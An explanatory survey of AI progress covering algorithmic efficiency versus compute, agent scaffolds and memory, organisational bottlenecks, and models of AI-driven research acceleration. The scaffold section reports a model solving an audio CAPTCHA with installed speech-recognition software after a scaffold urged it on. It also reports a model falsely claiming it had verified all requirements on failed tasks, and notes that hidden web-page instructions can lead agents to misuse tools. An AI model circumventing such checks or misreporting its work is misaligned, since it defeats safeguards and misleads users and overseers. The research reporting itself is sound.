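If much of the gain from better algorithms appears only when compute is plentiful, a forecaster cannot treat algorithms and compute as separate inputs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two toy models. In the usual one, capability equals A × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute, so doubling A doubles capability at any level of compute. In the other, capability equals min(A, T) × T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer uses more compute.

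The second model is deliberately extreme. Forethought made a more moderate calculation using an earlier version of the Gundlach results. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, with nearly all of the gain coming from the transformer. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven.

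More compute also makes good algorithms easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if researchers had so far missed the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's compute budgets that somebody would soon notice. A cap on training runs would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and a government that let training runs grow would find it hard to hold that progress back.

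Projecting this forward requires caution, since developers may have found methods that suit large budgets because they had large budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with little prospect of more compute would have had more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. We can't tell from the historical record how many such methods they would have found.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

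In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classify individual algorithmic advances by whether their gains depend on compute. Compute-independent advances give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones give little benefit or even do harm at low compute but help more as compute grows. They tested both kinds in language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps and comparing how many steps it took to match a baseline.

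Rotary position encoding is one of their compute-independent examples. It rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the model can compute how far apart two tokens are. This adds almost no computation. Sparse attention is a compute-dependent example. In a standard transformer, every token draws on all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of them, and in one version the work grows with n√n instead of n². This reduces the work a hundredfold for a text of 10,000 tokens, but for a short text the reduction is small and the model still loses information.

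| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored values to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The results fit the classification only in part. Both attention methods improved with model size, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but neither reached a gain above 1, so the experiment did not show the large benefit that defines a compute-dependent advance. The supposedly compute-independent advances, which were rotary encoding, layer normalisation and a faster implementation of attention, gave a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger.

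One reported result is also hard to reconcile with the method. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542). By the researchers' definition, that should mean a gain above 1, but they report 0.96. The test covered only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it illustrates the distinction better than it establishes which inventions fall on each side.

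Sanderson and colleagues' strongest evidence for an advance that depends on compute comes from the transformer's original test on English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The basic transformer beat it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a twentieth as much. At small scales, however, other researchers have found LSTMs more efficient than transformers. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that restrictions on chips would not stop progress, because some useful improvements need no extra compute.

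### Gains at a fixed scale

Several results support that conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the oldest, and the newest text gave a gain of 12.0. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, the compilers scraped far more of the web and trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

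Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains: 3.7 times 12.0 is 44, but making both changes together raised efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That is slow compared with the estimate of Ho and colleagues, but none of it came from larger budgets.

It is doubtful that large models would gain as much from filtering. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully. Patel and Han suspect that a large model can absorb poor text along with good, and that strict filtering may hurt it by leaving so little text that training has to repeat it dozens of times. Forethought cites work that found filtering less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from filtering would shrink with scale, while the gain from transformers grows.

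The 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2 is harder for Gundlach and colleagues to explain. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and matching it takes little compute by current standards, so neither of their two big changes explains much of the fall. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured training time, which can fall even when the number of operations doesn't. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, for instance, a faster implementation of attention cut one training run from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations. Still, such speedups would have to account for an implausibly large share of the 700-fold fall to leave only the 15-fold gain that Patel and Han measured.

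In a larger-scale example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year.

Some compute savings at a fixed scale still depend on someone having done a large training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and the small model could not have learned with so little compute without the teacher.

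### How fast algorithms improve each year

Recent estimates of the overall rate use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The 0.168 figure is uncertain, because the newest Llama family alone gives 0.12 and a yearly reduction of about 20-fold. The calculation also assumes that gains do not depend on scale, which the researchers lacked the data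 to test.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | recipes and text at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | pre-training methods, extrapolated along the growth in compute, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | pre-training loss of published models up to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6, or 9 for the most efficient models | benchmark scores, mostly reflecting pre-training |
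| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 | all training, including post-training |

The higher figures partly reflect a wider definition that includes post-training, which has brought large gains that the loss on ordinary text does not capture. Epoch AI estimates that the step to early reasoning models raised efficiency roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. Nobody has measured how post-training gains vary with scale. Forethought expects them to grow with it, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model is too weak to succeed at a task.

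Estimates can agree closely by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year alongside a study that found threefold. Amodei was talking about training, while the study measured the cost of running models, which can fall for different reasons.

Even with a single definition, the rate depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each built the same way but with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year. If mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, their gain over ordinary transformers does not grow.

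## What memory, tools and surrounding software add to a model

Compute, data and algorithms determine a model's parameters. The fourth input, integration, determines what people can do with the trained model. Much of integration is the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model, which many researchers call a harness.

### One cycle of a scaffold

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The scaffold then repeats a cycle:

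1. It assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. It calls the model, which returns text, such as a request to open a file.
3. It parses the request and checks that the user has permitted the action.
4. It runs the tool.
5. It adds the result to the history.
6. It returns to step 1, unless the model's output declares the task finished or the run has reached a limit on steps or time.

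*MedicalHarness* (2026) groups these steps into three procedures, which build the model's input, execute its output and determine when to stop. Any of them can cause a run to fail when the model could otherwise have completed it.

The prompt can outgrow the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding scaffold whose only tool is a command line. It never shortens the history of earlier steps, and with one model 11 of 45 attempts ended because the history no longer fit. Other scaffolds summarise the history, but a summary can drop something the model needs later. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added summarising to mini-SWE-agent for tasks that involve writing a whole program. This cut the text sent to two models by 54% and 77%, and their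 scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points.

The model's reply can also be cut off by a length limit. When this happens, OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue. In one set of runs, 34 of its attempts ended this way, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code had replies cut off in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue.

Parsing fails when the model gets the format wrong. In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K3 kept requesting file edits without supplying the new text. The OpenHands scaffold ends a run after several identical errors, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this reason. Kimi did not make this error in the openJiuwen scaffold, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

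The permission check matters because a tool can do damage. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a scaffold in which every model output is a proposal that the surrounding program must authorise before anything runs. If the permissions are too broad, instructions hidden in a web page can lead the model to misuse a tool that the user allowed for another purpose.

Tools can also hang. Li and colleagues describe two runs in which Kimi wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command to quit, so GIMP kept waiting for input. In one run, openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. Kimi's next outputs identified the missing command and confirmed that the finished image already existed, and the run succeeded in 11 minutes. The other run used the scaffold PI, which sets no time limit by default, and sat idle until the 40-minute deadline.

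Deciding when to stop may be the hardest step to get right. In 35 of 45 hard command-line tasks that Kimi failed in the openJiuwen scaffold, it finished by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared one frame of its output with a different frame from a reference model it had built itself, and got a perfect match. After the scaffold's reminder to check again, Kimi repeated the same faulty comparison for seven more turns, and 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

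A scaffold can also keep a model working when it should stop. In three scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA and asked the user to complete it. Two scaffolds ended the run there, but openJiuwen automatically sent two messages telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software and solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA. That run earned full marks, though many users would have preferred the runs that stopped.

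### Kinds of memory

The history lasts for one session. A later session can draw only on what the scaffold has saved, unless someone updates the model's parameters.

| Kind of memory | What a new session receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | nothing, unless the scaffold saves the text and sends it again | limited length, and models use the middle of a long text less reliably |
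| Stored notes | the facts, summaries and instructions that the agent wrote down | repeated summarising drops rare details |
| Retrieval | past records that a search finds relevant | the most similar record is often not the most useful |
| Learned skills | written procedures and working code | a bad procedure repeats the same mistake |
| Weight updates | changed parameters, with no text to look up | new learning can damage old knowledge |

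Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives an example of how repeated summarising can erase information from an agent's notes. A user tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction may survive the first summary, but after a week and three rounds of summarising it is probably lost. Keeping the full records avoids this loss but makes search harder. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share hardly any words with the question.

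*AstroMemBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate spacecraft, separates memory within a session from memory across sessions. An agent without external memory scored 62 points lower after a restart than in the same session. Adding a memory system called Mem0 recovered 55 of those points, and ordinary retrieval recovered 38. Within a session, the same additions raised the score by only about 5 points.

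Even within a single session, a model may not use information recorded earlier in its history. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) reports that memory helps when it brings back information that the agent saw earlier but no longer uses in its decisions.

Skills give an agent methods instead of facts. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that the agent can open when it needs them. Skills written by people raised success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points in three combinations of model and scaffold. When the agents wrote their own skills before starting, the rates fell by 8 to 12 points. Zhang and Long's *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examined 8,769 runs of the benchmark and traced part of the benefit to flaws in the grading. Excluding the affected tasks cut the average gain from human-written skills from 17.6 points to 15.3.

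Automatic methods can do better if they optimise a skill instead of using the first draft. On the same benchmark, the method in *Skill∞* (2026) reached a success rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for the agent's own unrefined skills.

Weight updates are the only kind of memory that changes the model itself. The system in *RPMem* (2026) turns each session into a small set of extra parameters and merges them with those from earlier sessions. It answered 85.5% of test questions correctly with a trained merging procedure and about 54% with the best simple rule, which averaged the parameters. The gap nearly doubled when the sessions had mixed content. Learning from one session appears much easier than combining many sessions without loss.

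### What integration was worth in 2023

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the benefit of such additions as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was at least that large.

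| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Retrieval | over 43 on one set of texts, lower on others | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
| Prompt to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
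| Agent that plans and searches (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from published results instead of running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrower than those from more training, since a calculator helps a model with arithmetic, while 20 times more training compute improves it at almost everything.

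### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

In 2026 several teams measured how much a model's score changes when they replace one working scaffold with another. Liu and Han also reran each model in an unchanged scaffold, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

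In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues also found small effects when they ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. But Li and colleagues, who tested 22 pairings of model and scaffold on three benchmarks, found some very large differences, and so did *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages.

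| Test | Model | Lowest and highest score across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (Liu and Han) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% and 95% |
| Programming (Dan and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | 96% and 97% |
| Programming (Dan and colleagues) | Inkling | 84% and 92% |
| Multilingual tasks (*PolyWorkBench*) | GLM-5.1 | 78% and 79% |
| Multilingual tasks (*PolyWorkBench*) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% and 92% |
| Command-line tasks (Li and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | 49% and 60% |
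| Command-line tasks (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 30% and 57% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. A model that solves 95% of the tasks in one scaffold has little room to improve in another. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so some of their smaller differences may be due to chance, but Claude's gap of 17 tasks out of 63 is probably too large to be. The best scaffold also depends on the model. On the command-line tasks, PI was the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra and the worst for Claude. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands, so PI's lack of a default limit hurt it less.

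The pattern is similar outside programming. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. One model ranked first, with 94% of cases correct, when the scaffold included a reviewer, but last, with 82%, when it could reach the bank's policy only through a search tool.

Changing a model's scaffold often affects costs more than scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), it changed success rates by at most 8 points but token costs by a factor of 40. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in the PI scaffold and $19.94 in another, where it solved fewer tasks.

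All of these experiments compare one scaffold with another, so they cannot show how much a model would lose without a scaffold. Even mini-SWE-agent supplies a loop and a command line, and the model could not change any files without them. Liu and Han cite a result that comes closer to measuring this loss. One scaffold solved 19% of the tasks in a benchmark when its developers had connected it minimally, and 73% when they had connected it fully. A bad connection can evidently reduce performance far more than a poor choice among well-connected scaffolds.

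Hu and colleagues tested each component separately by adding it to mini-SWE-agent. Tools for reading and editing files raised the scores of two models by 4.6 and 3.5 points on the program-writing tasks. Specialised subagents, which are extra model calls with their own history and a narrow assignment, added 5.9 and 4.5 points, but general-purpose subagents lowered the scores. All the components together added 7.4 and 6.2 points. In one task, the model had to reproduce an existing program by observing its behaviour. With the basic scaffold, it ran the program 133 times and its copy passed 25% of the tests, compared with 43 runs and 68% with all the components.

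However, an agent sometimes performs better with fewer tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

### Whether stronger models absorb the scaffold

Some of this machinery may only make up for weaknesses that later models will not have. The clearest precedent is the prompt to reason step by step, which developers now train models to do without being told. Gains from elaborate scaffolds have also shrunk. Hu and colleagues found in published bug-fixing scores that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with that model's successor. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores between 34% and 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across scaffolds, and between 73% and 78% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.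 The second range covers fewer scaffolds, though, and high scores leave less room for differences.

The trend can reverse on harder tasks. When Hu and colleagues asked models to write whole programs, only the newest ones consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Weaker models could not use OpenCode's extra features. A scaffold can therefore help weak models with easy tasks and strong models with hard ones, so the gain may shift to harder work as models improve instead of disappearing.

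Training can also make a model's performance depend more on the choice of scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. The models had learned the conventions of the first scaffold.

Some kinds of integration are much more likely than others to remain necessary as models improve. A better model may not need planning lists, reminders or a reviewer. But it would still need access to a customer's messages to know what the customer wrote this morning, because its training ended before then. If the model only returns text, it would also need a tool that sends mail, and permission to use it, to send the reply.

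A capable model might build most of its memory, tools and surrounding software itself. Given a command line and a disk, it could write its own notes, search tools and tests, and the good results of mini-SWE-agent suggest that strong models already need little more for ordinary programming. Integration would then still be necessary but would no longer be a bottleneck, at least where a command line can reach everything the task involves. In many workplaces it can't, because the information is in people's heads or in systems that software cannot access.

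### Learning during deployment

New employees often become much more useful over their first year, and much of that improvement comes from corrections and small discoveries that nobody writes down. A model with fixed parameters starts every session with the same abilities, and some researchers regard the ability to learn from experience as a missing condition for advanced AI. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, list learning and adaptation among five gaps in current systems. They object that memory "remains largely external to the model", so an agent can look up a new fact without revising its other beliefs to fit.

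The opposing view is that external memory can do the same job. Long context windows help for a while. Someone who reads for three hours a day takes in about 72,000 tokens, so K2-Horizon's 512,000-token window holds about a week of such reading. Beyond that, the agent depends on notes, retrieval and skills. The *AstroMemBench* results suggest that these can carry facts across a restart quite well, and the *Skill∞* results suggest that they can also carry methods, if something tests and refines them.

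The disagreement is about whether text can record what a person learns on the job. A note can record that a client dislikes long e-mails, but it is harder to write down how an experienced editor knows that a paragraph is in the wrong place. A model that reads a description of this judgement may not acquire it. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of the same work, when a difference between reading notes and learning on the job would show.

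Updating a model's weights could in principle teach it such judgement. But if every customer's copy learns separately, the developer has to check each copy for lost abilities and unsafe behaviour, and keep one customer's information from reaching another. Developers can already collect records from deployment and use them to train the next model. This improves the product every few months, but it is too slow to teach an agent about a particular office within days.

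Learning during deployment therefore looks necessary for jobs that depend on long local experience, and much less necessary for tasks that a newcomer could do from written instructions. Where it is necessary, experience must change later behaviour. Changing the model's parameters is one way to do that, but nobody has shown that it is the only way.

### Fitting models into organisations

A well-connected agent can still produce work faster than an organisation can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this with data on more than 100,000 software developers. The study compared the later output of each developer who adopted AI tools with that of one who had been similarly active a year earlier. With all the tools combined, lines of code rose about 17-fold and commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only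 50% and software releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work of reviewing, combining and releasing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which makes the two strong complements. In a simplified model with one stage and equal weights on both inputs, unlimited code would then raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

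Releases are an imperfect measure, because developers may put more into each one. But in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew while their total use in the first three months did not. In Eastwood's report for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests smaller teams and more staff for the late stages of development. Those changes would help with review and release but would not create demand for the extra apps.

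## Whether more of one input can make up for a shortage of another

In software development, Demirer and colleagues found that extra AI-written code was a poor replacement for the human effort of releasing it. In AI research, a laboratory can increasingly add labour by running more copies of its models, but it still has to test the resulting ideas on a limited supply of chips. How much the extra labour speeds up progress depends on how well it can replace experimental compute.

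### A production function for research

Economists often describe two such inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. At σ = 1 the last exponent involves division by zero, so economists use the formula's limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ), called the Cobb–Douglas function.

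Suppose the two weights are equal and compute stays fixed at K = 1. With L = 1, effort is 1 whatever σ is. Adding labour then gives:

| σ | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Unlimited L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 2/(1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1, raising L from 1 to 1,000 shrinks 1/L almost to zero but leaves 1/K unchanged, so effort rises from 1 to nearly 2, and no increase in L can push it past 2. At σ = 2, the formula becomes ((√K + √L)/2)², and the same increase in L raises effort to about 266.

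Every σ below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but at σ = 0.9 the ceiling is so high that even a thousandfold increase in labour leaves output far below it. A forecaster who knows only that compute and labour are complements therefore can't tell whether compute will soon hold research back. The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, γ. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1/γ, so it drops from 2 to 1.5 if γ rises from one-half to two-thirds.

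Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assumed that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1. They gave compute a weight of 0.20 because about 80% of the value added by US research and development organisations goes to employees. With these values, doubling compute raises output by 15%. This fits the record of papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled every two. Benchmark measures doubled faster, every 2.5 to 3 years, and Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's growing share of all computing may explain part of the difference. Because they assumed σ rather than estimating it, the fit is weak evidence about whether labour can replace compute.

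### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how AI companies changed their ratio of research compute to staff as the relative price of the two changed. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

When they used research compute itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Its input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This specification gave a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable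 from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training run becomes a thousand times bigger, an experiment at one-hundredth of full size costs a hundred times more than before. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The first specification uses the price of compute, which fell, so the growing share suggests that compute can replace other inputs. Because the second uses the price of a large experiment, which rose, the same trend suggests that companies can't easily replace compute with other inputs.

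Which specification fits better depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. The second fits better when an algorithm's gains depend on scale, since a small test can miss its value. Whitfill and Wu allow for results that carry over from small models to large ones, but only at a fixed rate. If AI systems were better than human researchers at extrapolating from small runs, they could learn more with the same chips.

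The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated experiments at about nine times final training runs for the same company and year. A wrong ratio would matter little if it were constant, but assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and the second specification is meant to measure the effect of that number.

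The second result has a further problem. The regression explains the ratio of research compute to staff partly by training compute, and research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute. The two sides of the equation therefore move together by construction, which may have pushed the estimate of σ toward zero. The staff figures also do not separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

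The answer matters most for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve at an ever-increasing rate without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this can happen only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers would then eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the growing AI workforce more than compensates.

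### How much compute past inventions took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. All the training runs in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be validated without a full training run.

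About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.38. If that growth continued, the median innovation of this kind would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

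A σ between the two estimates would fit these figures better than either extreme. If useful experiments had to stay at a fixed fraction of the largest training run, the compute behind each innovation should have grown about fivefold a year, as training runs did. On a logarithmic scale, it grew a little over half as fast. Researchers evidently needed, or at least chose to run, larger experiments over time, but those experiments did not have to grow as fast as the largest training runs.

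Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed laboratories never published, so they understate the compute that research used. But researchers were working when chips were plentiful, and they might have managed with less compute.

### Feedback from capability to research

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI's help with research as one link in a loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

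Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%. The strength of this loop is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly, because they provide something to build on but use up the easy ideas. If 1% better algorithms directly speed up discovery by 0.3% on balance, the total is 1.1. A 1% improvement in algorithms then speeds up discovery by 1.1%, so the growth rate rises even with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, which requires a total above 1. At exactly 1 growth is steady, and below 1 it gradually slows.

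How well one input can replace another affects the link from capability to discovery. If models cannot replace large experiments or human judgement, the 0.4 in the example falls as those inputs run short, and an acceleration that has already begun can stop.

To compare the condition with data, the researchers rewrite it as a product of three numbers:

- *The return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1.
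- *The response of capability to algorithms* is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale built from many benchmarks, and a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.
- *The response of research to capability* is the proportional rise in research productivity for each additional ECI point.

The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, which take roughly 15% more research effort, so each point must increase research effort by at least that much.

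To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no net help at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point. The true number may well be lower, because they consider the fourfold figure too high and labour is only one of the inputs to research. However, 9% is an average over the period, and they expect the value of an extra point to be rising.

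The 15% threshold is no more certain. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which quantities laboratories would need to publish.

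### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

The model by Cunningham and colleagues measures AI's contribution to research with a single capability score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61.

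If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit research output. When AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. A laboratory whose chips do the work of five researchers for each human employee can raise its output at most sixfold, however many tasks its models learn.

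A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires each kind of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns to research that must both exceed 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above 1. He derives the capability return, 3.45, from the time horizon of leading models, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to algorithms. He then assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

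Tadepalli recalculated both returns 200,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges in published studies. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The efficiency growth estimates he combines range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and using it alone would give an efficiency return of about 0.1. The capability estimate uses 96 test tasks to represent all AI research.

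Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the more likely obstacle applies only to replacing human labour with AI labour. The model does not include experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an acceleration that passes both of the model's tests.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge AI's contribution to AI research mainly from surveys and from figures that companies chose to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closer to measuring this contribution directly. For eleven weeks, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

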